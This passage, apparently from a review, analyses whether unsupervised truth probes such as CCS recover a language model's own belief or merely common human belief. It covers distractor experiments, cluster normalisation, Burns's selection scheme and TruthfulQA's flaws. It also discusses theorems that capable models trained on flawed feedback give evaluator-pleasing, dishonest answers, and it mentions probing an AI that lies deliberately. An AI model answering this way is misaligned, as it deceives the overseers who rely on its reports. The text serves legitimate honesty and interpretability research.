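In the third experiment, the prompt does not include the answer Alice would give to the question that the probe classifies. It contains three worked examples in which Alice chooses between two topics for a short text. She answers correctly about an album but gives the wrong topic for two companies, and the prompt includes an explanation that she dislikes capitalism and always does this. A fourth text follows, with one of the two choices filled in as Alice's answer. Half of these final texts are about companies, and the other half are about 13 other topics, such as animals and films.

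Almost half of the 50 CCS probes in Chinchilla-70B gave Alice's wrong answer on the company texts but still did well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly gave the correct topic for the company texts, although a plot of the activations showed that these methods could have split the texts by Alice's answers instead.

This is better evidence that a probe can track a character's view than the stated opinion is, since matching two words can't explain it. However, the final text ends with "Alice says" and a choice, and when the text is about a company, choosing the wrong topic makes that sentence true. A probe that gives Alice's answer may therefore be detecting whether the sentence about Alice is true.

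The effect may also be limited to Chinchilla-70B. T5-FLAN-XXL classified both kinds of text accurately, and the probes in T5-11B mainly learned to distinguish companies from everything else. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, the model's own accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% when Alice was prejudiced, but most CCS probes still gave the correct topic and none consistently followed Alice. Burns and colleagues had hoped that probes would stay accurate in this way when a model's output was wrong. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B is too small to represent Alice's view prominently.

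### The wording of the prompt

In the last of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt without adding a rival feature. They took the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, attached a true or false answer to each, and had the probes judge whether the answer was true. They compared a plain prompt with one that included instructions to take each question literally and avoid "any common myths". A third prompt described the same instructions as given to a Professor Smith.

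In Chinchilla-70B, accuracy was lower with the plain prompt than with the other two, especially for principal component analysis and k-means. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give exact figures. The differences were less systematic in the other two models, and most results for T5-11B were near chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected truth would not depend on the prompt's instructions.

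These accuracies on TruthfulQA can't separate truth from common belief, although the dataset looks suited to doing so, because Farquhar and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, reversed the answers of any probe that scored below 50%. Suppose most people accept every false answer in the set and reject every true one. A probe that perfectly detected common belief would score 0%, and reversing its answers would raise that to 100%. The real set is less extreme, but the reversal still hides the below-50% score that would identify a probe that detects common belief.

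Laurito and colleagues repeated the test in Mistral-7B. They relied on CommonClaim because accuracies on TruthfulQA varied too much between probes to support any conclusion, and because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. On CommonClaim, CCS averaged 66% accuracy with the plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. Principal component analysis rose from 66% to 79%, while logistic regression trained on labels stayed at 81%.

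CommonClaim's labels follow common belief, so if the warning about myths had moved the probes towards truth, their agreement with the labels should have fallen slightly on statements such as the one about camels. Overall agreement rose by 10 to 13 points, so some other effect must account for most of the gain. Better answers from the model are an unlikely cause, because its own accuracy fell from 72% to 65% when the professor was added. The instructions may have made the difference between "true" and "false" answers more prominent.

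### Why capture by common belief would be hard to see

In the experiments with random words and with Alice's stated opinion, the rival feature was independent of the right answer, so a probe that followed it scored about 50% and the failure was obvious. Common belief, by contrast, is in the data without anyone inserting it, and it nearly always agrees with the right answer.

The two-number example from the section on labelled probes shows how much this matters. For each question, let T be +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let B be the same for the popular answer. After the averages have gone, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations is

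2(T·t + B·b).

The table gives the direction that principal component analysis finds for t = (1, 0) when common belief is represented strongly and when it is represented weakly.

| Questions on which truth and belief differ | b | Direction found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | (0, 2) | (1, 2.02) | 99% |
| 50% | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 50% |
| 1% | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.49) | 100% |
| 50% | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 100% |

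If the model represents common belief more strongly than truth, the method gives the popular answer wherever the two differ. Following a feature that is independent of truth, as in the Banana and Shed test, lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. With ordinary data, following common belief lowers it by one point, which nobody would notice.

The table also shows that a labelled mass-mean probe finds the pure truth direction when truth and belief are independent, even if belief is twice as strong. With belief that strong, principal component analysis finds belief instead. Adding more questions that separate truth from belief would therefore reveal this mistake but not correct it.

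The experiments with added features show that a probe can learn a rival feature, but not that this happened in the original tests. CCS often scored well above 50% in those tests, so most of the probes cannot have learned a feature independent of the right answer. They could still have learned a feature that almost always agreed with the right answer, and common belief is one of the few realistic candidates.

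### The credences and the replies

Farquhar and colleagues also looked for a case in which CCS found a group's unstated beliefs. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs and checked whether the probes' answers matched those beliefs. This is closer to common belief than anything in the published experiments, but it didn't work. The probes were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. Farquhar and colleagues list several possible reasons, including a bug in their code, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and a mistaken hypothesis.

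After the experiment, most of the five researchers still gave the hypothesis a 90–95% probability of being correct and one gave it 75%, though all were less confident than before. They were also more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for putting alignment strategies into practice, and 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of unlabelled methods based on consistency. The researchers had spent a long time trying to make CCS work, and only part of their confidence comes from the experiments. The rest comes from the argument that a capable model will represent other people's beliefs in much the same way as its own.

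Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns and colleagues mainly about whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that CCS finds. They see no evidence that it is, because the view of some simulated person could agree with the human labels as often as the model's own knowledge would.

One commenter thought the question was badly posed for a model like Chinchilla-70B. Its developers trained it only to predict human text, so in the commenter's view it contains nothing but human simulators. The closest thing to knowledge in it would be an average of all human opinion, which it calculates first and then adjusts for the particular writer. The commenter would look for this average about halfway through the layers.

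If this argument were right, common belief would be the best any probe could find in such a model. But it assumes that a model needs only people's opinions to predict what they write. What people write also depends on facts they observe or look up, so a model can gain from representing those facts even where most people have them wrong. The test with Alice's stated opinion also gives little support for the proposed order of calculation, since the probes followed Alice at every layer. However, the test is weak evidence about the order because the text stated her opinion outright.

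### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix in 2024. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, which cancels what is opposite in the two texts, such as whether the proposed answer is right, and keeps what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages. Within each cluster, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The original method subtracts averages taken over the whole dataset.

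If a cluster contains only "Banana" texts, the combination of word and answer depends on the answer alone, so subtracting the averages removes that combination. About half of the reviews in the cluster are positive and half negative, so the difference between right and wrong answers remains. The table gives the average accuracy in Mistral-7B.

| Test | Method | Original normalisation | Within clusters |
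|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | Principal component analysis | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Principal component analysis | 68% | 69% |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | CCS | 76% | 76% |

The repair clearly works against random words, and it usually helped in the five other models Laurito and colleagues tried. The result for Alice's opinion is harder to interpret, because most of the unrepaired CCS probes in Mistral-7B were near chance on the reviews, but only a few of them matched Alice's opinion. The repair may therefore have removed some other source of error.

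Common belief would defeat the method even if the clusters separated the questions perfectly by their popular answer. Suppose truth and belief differ on 1% of the questions, and consider the cluster in which the popular answer is "Yes". B is +1 throughout, so subtracting the averages removes it. But T is +1 for 99% of the cluster, so the subtraction removes most of the truth as well. If the two differ on a share d of the questions, the share of the variance in T that survives is

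1 − (1 − 2d)² = 4d(1 − d).

This is 100% at d = 50%, about 4% at d = 1%, and zero if truth and belief always agree. Laurito and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation within each cluster, but this recovers little of the loss in real activations, where each number reflects many features at once. The probe would probably find a feature unrelated to truth or belief. Removing a rival feature requires data in which truth still varies when the rival is held fixed.

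Independence isn't enough either. Suppose popular opinion was wrong on exactly half the questions in a dataset. The average of a contrast pair could contain information about the popular answer, the right answer or both. If the clusters followed the right answer, the subtraction would remove truth and leave common belief. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the averages containing no information about the right answer, which they say seems to be the case in practice. They also say the method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from the knowledge of someone it simulates.

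### Checking a statement against its opposite

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) also extend CCS in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. Their polarity-aware version compares a probe's scores on two opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." They say their goal is to measure whether a probe is consistent, not to make it more accurate.

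Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four scores. Call them s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement and u⁺ and u⁻ for the harmful one. The two measures are

polar consistency = ½[(s⁺ − u⁻)² + (s⁻ − u⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − u⁺) × sign(u⁻ − s⁻)

contradiction index = s⁺u⁺ + s⁻u⁻.

Polar consistency and the contradiction index are both close to zero for a consistent and confident probe. Polar consistency becomes negative if the probe scores the safe statement higher with one ending and the harmful statement higher with the other. The contradiction index is high if the probe gives both statements high scores or both low scores.

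Sadiekh and colleagues applied the measures to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which in the larger models changed polar consistency by an average of 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322. The corresponding changes were only 0.030 and 0.073 when they used a mixed set that included rephrased pairs instead of pairs built with "not". The measures are therefore much more sensitive to negation than to ordinary changes of wording.

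They don't distinguish truth from common belief. The table shows them applied to "The colour red does not make bulls angry" in place of the safe statement and "The colour red makes bulls angry" in place of the harmful one.

| What the probe detects | s⁺ | s⁻ | u⁺ | u⁻ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Common belief | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 |

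Sadiekh and colleagues also measure how accurately the probes separate harmful statements from safe ones. Some harmful stereotypes are false statements that people believe, so they could help separate truth from common belief if someone recorded how many people accept each one. But the datasets label only which statement is harmful, and a probe could tell harmful statements from safe ones by how offensive they are, without detecting truth or belief.

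## Whether further constraints could separate model belief from human belief

Common belief can satisfy the consistency checks in CCS and its extensions. Burns expected this problem, and soon after releasing CCS in 2022 he sketched how further constraints might identify a model's own belief. He was considering a future language model that knows things no person knows and doesn't try to hide what it represents.

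### Burns's selection scheme

The scheme rests on four premises:

1. The model consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that are consistent under negation in the way truth is.
2. Researchers can find all of these features with something like CCS.
3. One of them is the model's own belief about whether a statement is true.
4. A few more bits of information, obtained without labels, are enough to pick that one out.

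One bit of information can pick between two features, three bits among eight, and ten bits among 1,024. Burns imagined that one to three bits would usually remain, and he thought that even if ten remained, most of the work would be done.

He expected few truth-like features because few would help a model predict text. For a random question, it helps the model to represent whether an answer is right and whether a person would accept it. Representing whether Bill Gates would accept it rarely helps unless the text mentions him.

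One commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose a model stores each fact in its own coordinate, as +1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. Any direction in which each weight is +1 or −1 then gives every fact and its negation opposite scores. Three facts allow 2³ = 8 such directions, and d facts allow 2^d. The previous section described a proof that some probe fits any pattern of answers, and in this example that probe can be linear. The commenter doubted that real models store individual facts this way, but thought they might store groups of facts this way, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. With 100 groups, choosing the right combination of signs would take 100 bits.

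Another commenter objected that a model has too few parameters to compute exponentially many features. But CCS accepts any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model computes a separate feature along it.

Listing the features is also hard. Burns suggested finding one, then searching for another with low loss that is uncorrelated with the first. If truth and common belief differ on a fraction d of the questions, equally often in each direction, their correlation is 1 − 2d. At d = 1% this is 0.98, so a search that had already found common belief would miss truth because the two are too strongly correlated. To find both, the search would need questions on which they differ about half the time.

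Burns argued that a model would represent its own belief. He imagined a prompt with very hard questions, all answered correctly. A good predictor should continue with correct answers, and representing whether each answer is true would help it do so. He gave a 75–80% probability that future models will represent truth in this way, but most of that depended on researchers being able to adjust the prompt or the training to make it happen.

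Experiments with false-belief stories offer some support. In the standard story, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes could decode both what the character believed and what was actually true, and shifting activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models did on such tasks. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar separation in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also processes video.

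In these stories belief and fact differ by design, and the researchers had labels for both. The results therefore show that a model can represent the two separately, but not that a search without labels would find both. A model may also represent popular opinion about bulls differently from a character's belief about a cupboard.

### The "don't know" test

Suppose the search returns exactly two features, the model's own belief and what a human would say. Burns proposed telling them apart with questions that the model can answer and no human can. Researchers would not need to know the answers, because the human-belief feature should be near 0.5 on these questions, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1.

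The table applies the test to four questions. The scores are made up, and the test picks whichever feature is further from 0.5.

| Question | Human-belief feature | Model's own belief | What the test picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this newly designed molecule dissolve in water? | 0.50 | 0.95 | Model's belief |
| Is the number of stars in the Milky Way even? | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| Does the colour red make bulls angry? | 0.95 | 0.05 | Neither |
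| Did Nero order the fire that burned Rome in AD 64? | 0.85 | 0.50 | Human belief |

The test correctly picks the model's belief on the molecule question. The star question gives no information, because nobody can count the stars. On the bull question, the two features give opposite answers with equal confidence. The test picks the wrong feature on the Nero question, because many people have heard that he burned Rome, while a well-informed model would give that a probability near 0.5. Averaged over the four questions, the human-belief feature is 0.20 away from 0.5 and the model-belief feature is 0.225 away, which is almost a tie.

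A commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant information but someone has deceived them. The people watching the diamond on a doctored video are an example. Burns agreed that such cases are common, but answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

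Burns's answer handles the bull and Nero questions, because anyone choosing questions would know that people have views on those and could leave them out. It amounts to running CCS on questions like the one about the molecule, where the confidence loss penalises a probe that stays at 0.5.

But a mixture of truth and common belief, such as the direction (2, 4) from the section on labelled probes, can also pass the test. That direction gives confident, correct answers to questions without a popular answer, but a wrong answer about bulls. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of how a feature behaves on misconceptions, unless the earlier search separated truth from belief completely.

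Another commenter suggested that a model might also represent whether a claim fits the worldview of the most accurate authors, a feature that would be harder to rule out. A model could extend that worldview to a new molecule and be confident about the answer. The feature would be wrong only where even those authors share an error. Burns thought models probably would represent something like this by default in many settings. He expected that representing the truth itself would improve prediction in at least some other settings, and hoped that would be enough.

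The commenter who gave the counterexample about separate facts also proposed a way to avoid choosing between features. Adapted to truth, the rule is to accept a statement only if no consistent feature classifies it as false. This would reject both "The colour red makes bulls angry", which conflicts with the model's own belief, and the correct statement that red does not make bulls angry, which conflicts with common belief. If there were 2^d consistent directions, the rule would reject almost everything, so it still needs a way to exclude the arbitrary ones.

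Another suggestion was to prefer the feature that best respects implications. If a feature scores "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also score "Q" as true. The commenter who proposed this assumed that more intelligent systems have more consistent beliefs, so a superhuman model's beliefs would be more consistent than people's. Current models may be too inconsistent for this to work. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on true, false and "neither" statements and found little exact coherence in their representations, though it argues that approximate coherence is still worth measuring.

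Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI lies deliberately, so he guessed that its representations would contain information about when it is lying, and that researchers could look for this information. This approach doesn't apply to common belief, because people who hold a misconception don't know they are wrong.

### How simply a model represents truth

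Paul Christiano, who led the report with the diamond example, liked the work but thought Burns put too much weight on the absence of labels. He thought that unlabelled methods mostly work when a model represents truth simply enough, and that labelled methods with a complexity penalty need much the same condition. If a linear probe can read truth directly, answering honestly is far simpler than almost any strategy of working out what would look true to a person, so either kind of method should find the honest strategy.

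Christiano would therefore use whatever labels are available, since they can only make success more likely. If a method works only with labels, he would assume it has overfitted. He values unlabelled methods mainly as a check.

Burns accepted that methods such as clustering need a simple representation. But he hoped to combine enough properties that only truth would have all of them, even if its representation was not especially simple. He doubted that human supervision would help much with this.

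They also disagreed somewhat about future models. Burns expected them to represent truth much as current ones represent whether a text is positive or negative. Christiano found it less clear why a model that understands things people don't would represent the truth of English sentences so simply. He still thought this more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level.

Christiano was also more cautious about the 2022 results. He was not surprised that CCS could match a model's direct answers, because a model probably has a clear internal representation of the answer it is about to give. The match would then be weak evidence that CCS finds anything beyond that predicted answer.

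A simplicity constraint helps against a human simulator that has to reason about each case, because a linear probe can't do that reasoning, but not against a widely shared opinion that the model has already computed. Christiano thought other truth-like features would not be a big problem if researchers could find a very simple representation of truth, but common belief may be equally simple to represent.

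### Criteria for calling a representation a belief

Burns looks for properties that only a model's belief would have. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start instead from philosophical theories of belief and ask what an internal representation must do to count as a belief. They propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The table describes each criterion and whether a representation of common belief would also meet it.

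| Criterion | What it requires | Would common belief meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on statements whose truth the model should have learned | Yes; 99% if truth and belief differ on 1% |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, survives rewording and covers combined statements | Mostly |
| Uniformity | The same representation, decoded in the same way, works in every subject | Yes, wherever people have opinions |
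| Use | The model uses it to decide what to output | Yes, at least when predicting human text |

Whether a feature for common belief is coherent depends on how the model represents common belief. Suppose 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B, and the two opinions are independent, so only 36% believe both. A feature for "most people believe this" would be on for A and on for B but off for "A and B", which is incoherent. A feature for the share of people who believe a statement would have values of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.36, which are coherent because an average of coherent opinions obeys the laws of probability. The majority feature is also coherent on ordinary facts that nearly everyone believes. If 98% of people believe each of two facts, about 96% believe both, so the feature would be on for each fact and for their conjunction.

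Herrmann and Levinstein recognise part of this problem. They say that "believed by most Westerners" satisfies coherence, and that "true and believed by most Westerners" would coincide with truth on usable datasets. They conclude that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, and hope that the criteria will work better together. Combining them adds little against common belief, because common belief comes close to meeting all four criteria.

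Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion could better separate model belief from human belief if researchers chose the test statements differently. The criterion uses statements with known answers that the model should get right, and these could include common misconceptions that are corrected in the training text. A representation of common belief would be inaccurate on those statements. Researchers can't apply the criterion to questions with no settled answer, such as whether humans have free will, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that these are among the questions on which people would most like to know a model's view.

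Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used linear probes to test language models against the criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard take these results as support for the view that models can have beliefs, on some philosophical accounts. But a representation of common belief could produce the same results on statements that most people judge correctly.

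Use might separate model belief from human belief in tasks where popular opinion offers no guidance. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether one number representing a hidden belief can predict a model's responses to several related questions. It covers screening for chronic kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. There is no popular opinion about whether a particular patient has kidney disease, so a number that predicts the model's answers and decisions in that task is a better candidate for model belief. A probe that matched this number could still follow common belief elsewhere, as the mixed direction (2, 4) does.

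### What the impossibility result covers

Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that certain kinds of training can't guarantee an honest model. They represent the world as a diagram of causally linked variables. The model and an evaluator each observe some of the variables, and the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the model considers most likely.

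To simplify, the proofs assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and refer to them in the same language. They also assume that the model is never wrong about what it observes directly, and that training makes it "robustly capable", meaning that it gets the highest possible expected reward in every situation the training covers.

If a model is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so correct feedback rewards honesty. The problem arises when the evaluator makes mistakes. Two theorems formalize the earlier argument about the human simulator.

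- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest. It gives the answer the evaluator would accept, because that earns more reward.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a model that copies the evaluator.

In the proof for an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training, the true answer and the evaluator's answer always earn the same training reward, so a model that pursues the evaluator's answer performs perfectly. If the training procedure does not favor any perfectly performing model over another, it may return this one.

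Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer labels all 1,000 training programs correctly but would miss the faults in 40 of 100 deliberately deceptive ones. A model that has learned to spot faults and a model that has learned to predict the engineer would both get a perfect score in training, but the model that predicts the engineer would be wrong on 40 of the deceptive programs.

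Common misconceptions are learnable mistakes, like the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiment. An evaluator's random mistakes do less harm, since a model can't predict them and may still do best by being honest.

The impossibility theorem about perfect training feedback shows only that such feedback does not guarantee an honest model. It does not estimate how likely a dishonest one is. It also assumes that training does not favour any candidate model over another. Real training methods do favour some solutions, and if Christiano is right that honest answering is simpler, they could favour the honest model.

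The result doesn't directly apply to probes, because it covers training that depends only on a model's behaviour, while a probe reads activations without changing the model. Friedl and colleagues defer the study of feedback based on a model's internals to future work.

Similar reasoning applies to fitting a labelled probe when truth and common belief agree on every training statement. The fitting procedure is still biased towards one of the two, but this may just be the one the model represents more strongly. Burns's test is meant to provide a better basis for choosing between them, using information about confidence that a model's answers alone might not reveal.

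Developers could also reward a model for answers that agree with a probe. This feedback would depend on more than behaviour, so the theorems as stated would not rule out success. But if the probe followed common belief on misconceptions, the model could learn the probe's mistakes and earn more reward by repeating them. Training might also change the activations until the probe no longer worked. Burns agreed that his proposal was not robust enough for developers to train a model against it.

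## Tests on statements that are widely believed and false

Burns designed his constraints for questions whose answers nobody knows. When researchers know the answers, they can check a probe more directly by scoring it on statements that most people get wrong. But misconceptions differ from ordinary facts in ways other than how many people believe them. For example, their corrections often contain "not", and the misconceptions themselves appear often in text. A convincing test has to show that these differences don't explain the probe's scores.

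### A design with four kinds of statement

The most informative test uses all four combinations of truth and belief. The table gives an example of each.

| | Most people accept it | Most people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "A bull can outrun most people." | "A waving white cape makes bulls charge." |
| False | "The colour red makes bulls angry." | "The colour green makes bulls sleepy." |

Ordinary probing datasets consist almost entirely of accepted truths and rejected falsehoods. Rejected truths and believed falsehoods are needed to distinguish a probe that follows truth from one that follows belief, but a test that used only those would be hard to interpret. A probe that followed truth and belief equally would score about 50% on them, and so would a probe that had learned nothing. Adding accepted truths and rejected falsehoods to the test distinguishes these two probes, because only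 the first would reliably classify them correctly. Including all four combinations in the training data also stops a mass-mean probe from learning belief along with truth.

The four groups should also match in topic, length, negation and text likelihood. The examples are all affirmative sentences about bulls, six or seven words long. Rejected truths are the hardest to write, because the easiest way is to negate a misconception ("The colour red does not make bulls angry"). If most of the rejected truths contained "not", a probe that responded to negation could be mistaken for a truth probe.

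Researchers need to match the four groups on likelihood because people have written the claim about red far more often than the one about green. They can do this by choosing statements so that the average probability the model assigns is similar in each group. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model makes an error based on a strong association, its internal computation can be nearly identical to the one that recalls a fact. It concluded that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, whether or not that information is correct. Red and angry bulls are strongly associated, so a probe might classify the claim about red as true for that reason alone, even if the model had no representation of what people believe.

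Researchers need to measure belief because the people who write the statements can only guess what others think. Many people may well accept the sentence about the white cape. If a researcher has 50 statements of each kind and wants 200 adults to judge each one as true, false or "don't know", the study needs 40,000 judgements, or 1,000 people judging 40 statements each. The share who accept a statement would have a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of at most 3.5 percentage points.

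It also helps to ask the model about each statement and record its answer. If a model has never learned that red doesn't anger bulls, a probe that perfectly tracks the model's own belief will label "red angers bulls" as true, and so will a probe that tracks common belief. Researchers can avoid confusing the two kinds of probe by separately analysing the statements that the model gets wrong.

### Estimating the effects of truth and belief

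A regression estimates how much each property contributes to the probe's score:

score = β₀ + β_T·T + β_B·B + β_L·L + error.

T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. B is 2s − 1, where s is the share of people who accept the statement, so it runs from −1 (nobody) to +1 (everybody). L is the statement's text likelihood, included in case the matching was imperfect. A probe that detects truth has a large β_T and a β_B near zero, and a probe that detects common belief has the reverse.

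Suppose the four groups are equal in size and likelihood, everyone agrees about every statement, and the average scores are as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| False | −0.6 | −1.6 |

The true statements average 1.5 and the false ones −1.1, so β_T is half the difference, or 1.3. The accepted statements average 0.7 and the rejected ones −0.3, so β_B is 0.5. If every statement scored close to its group's average, a cut-off of zero would classify all of them correctly, so accuracy alone would not show that belief affects the score.

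Adding a T × B term would detect a different kind of probe, one that gives high scores only to statements that are both true and commonly believed.

Accuracy on the tie-breaking statements is still the simplest number to report. If a probe's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent statements has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For n = 50 and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 36% and 64%. Fifty statements are enough to distinguish a probe that almost always tracks truth, which would score close to 100%, from one that almost always tracks common belief, which would score close to zero, but too few to distinguish 50% from 60%. With 200 statements, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. Ten rewordings of the claim about bulls would add little,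 because a probe that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong.

Ordinary datasets are much less informative about the separate effects of truth and belief than their size suggests. If truth and belief differ on a share d of the n statements, equally often in each direction, the precision of β_T and β_B depends on n × 4d(1 − d) instead of n. For 1,500 statements and d = 1%, this is 59, so the dataset would estimate the two effects about as precisely as 59 statements divided evenly among the four groups.

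### How TruthfulQA was put together

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the best-known collection of misconceptions, *TruthfulQA*. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that they expected some people to answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Each question has true and false reference answers and a source. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so claims that hold only within a tradition, such as astrology, count as false.

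Lin and colleagues wanted to test whether language models imitate human mistakes, so they tried their first questions on GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 questions without testing them. The best model they evaluated gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

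Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Lin and colleagues think this is because larger models are better at reproducing what people write, including the mistakes. The larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but no misconception. These controls partly serve the purpose of the accepted truths and rejected falsehoods in the four-way design.

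TruthfulQA has a serious gap as a test of probes because nobody surveyed how many people believe its false answers. A question that "some humans would answer falsely" could be one that only a tenth of people get wrong. Some of the false answers come from fiction, such as those about staking a vampire or all AI systems obeying the Three Laws of Robotics, and most people probably don't believe those. If the false answer were the popular one on only 30% of the questions, a probe that perfectly detected common belief would score 70%. An accuracy of 70% on TruthfulQA is therefore not by itself evidence that a probe detects truth. The human participant's score of 94% doesn't establish how common the mistakes are, since it comes from one person who could look things up.

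The filtering adds another complication because Lin and colleagues chose questions based on GPT-3's mistakes as well as people's. If a probe in GPT-3 classified a false answer as true, the probe might only be detecting what the model believed.

### Probes trained on ordinary facts

*how well do truth probes generalise*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of about 1,500 probes trained on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets included those of Burns and colleagues and of Marks and Tegmark. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy achieved by training directly on the dataset being tested. The best probe, a mass-mean probe trained only to judge the topics of texts, kept 92.8% of it on average.

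The author then scored all the probes on TruthfulQA to check whether they had merely learned which statements people are likely to make. Of the probes that transferred well, 94.6% appeared to measure something more than likelihood, but likelihood is an easy baseline to beat on this dataset. When Lin and colleagues used earlier models' likelihoods to score the reference answers, the results were mostly worse than random guessing. A probe could therefore beat likelihood and still accept many misconceptions. Many of the probes also did worse than the model itself did when it was prompted to give calibrated answers.

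In the comments on *how well do truth probes generalise*, its author distinguished truth from likely statements and from what humans think, but was not confident that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what humans think. A researcher who had worked on *The Geometry of Truth* agreed.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report much weaker transfer across five question-answering datasets, including TruthfulQA, in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained on one dataset had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. If the combined training data include correctly labeled misconceptions, however, the higher figures do not show how a probe trained only on ordinary facts would classify misconceptions.

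Part of the disagreement may come from how the two tests are scored. The LessWrong post mostly checks whether the true answer to a question scores higher than a false answer to the same question, so differences between questions don't affect the result. AUC compares answers across the whole dataset, so it also falls if a probe scores all the answers to one question higher than those to another.

### Probes trained on the misconceptions themselves

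Cho and colleagues also trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on held-out questions from it. The AUC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. These probes learned to give low scores to widely believed falsehoods, which a probe that detected only common belief could not do. But they were trained on examples that labeled such falsehoods as false, so the result doesn't show what a probe trained on ordinary facts detects.

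Probes trained on TruthfulQA often fail on ordinary facts. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA using LLaMA2-7b-chat. It scored 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets. A mass-mean probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

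One possible reason is that training on misconceptions alone confuses truth with unpopularity. If people reject every true answer in the training data and accept every false one, the fitted direction combines the two, and it could even score ordinary true statements below false ones. Liu and colleagues suspected that their probe had picked up features peculiar to the dataset. Later findings about the dataset's wording make this plausible too. When the team trained on a collection of more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70%, and variety mattered more than the number of examples.

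### Defects that could mislead a probe study

In September 2026, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues showed in *Judging by the Cover* that the wording of TruthfulQA's answers often reveals whether they are true. They used the newer two-choice version, which has 790 pairs of answers, one true and one false. For each answer, they computed six simple features, including its length, the number of negations and the use of hedging words. A logistic regression on these features, without access to the question, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

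The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, so true answers contain more negations than false ones. A probe that responded to "not" would therefore score above 50% without detecting truth. It would also reject many popular misconceptions, so it would seem to detect truth rather than common belief. The risk is greatest for probes trained on TruthfulQA, but a probe trained on ordinary facts can also respond to negation.

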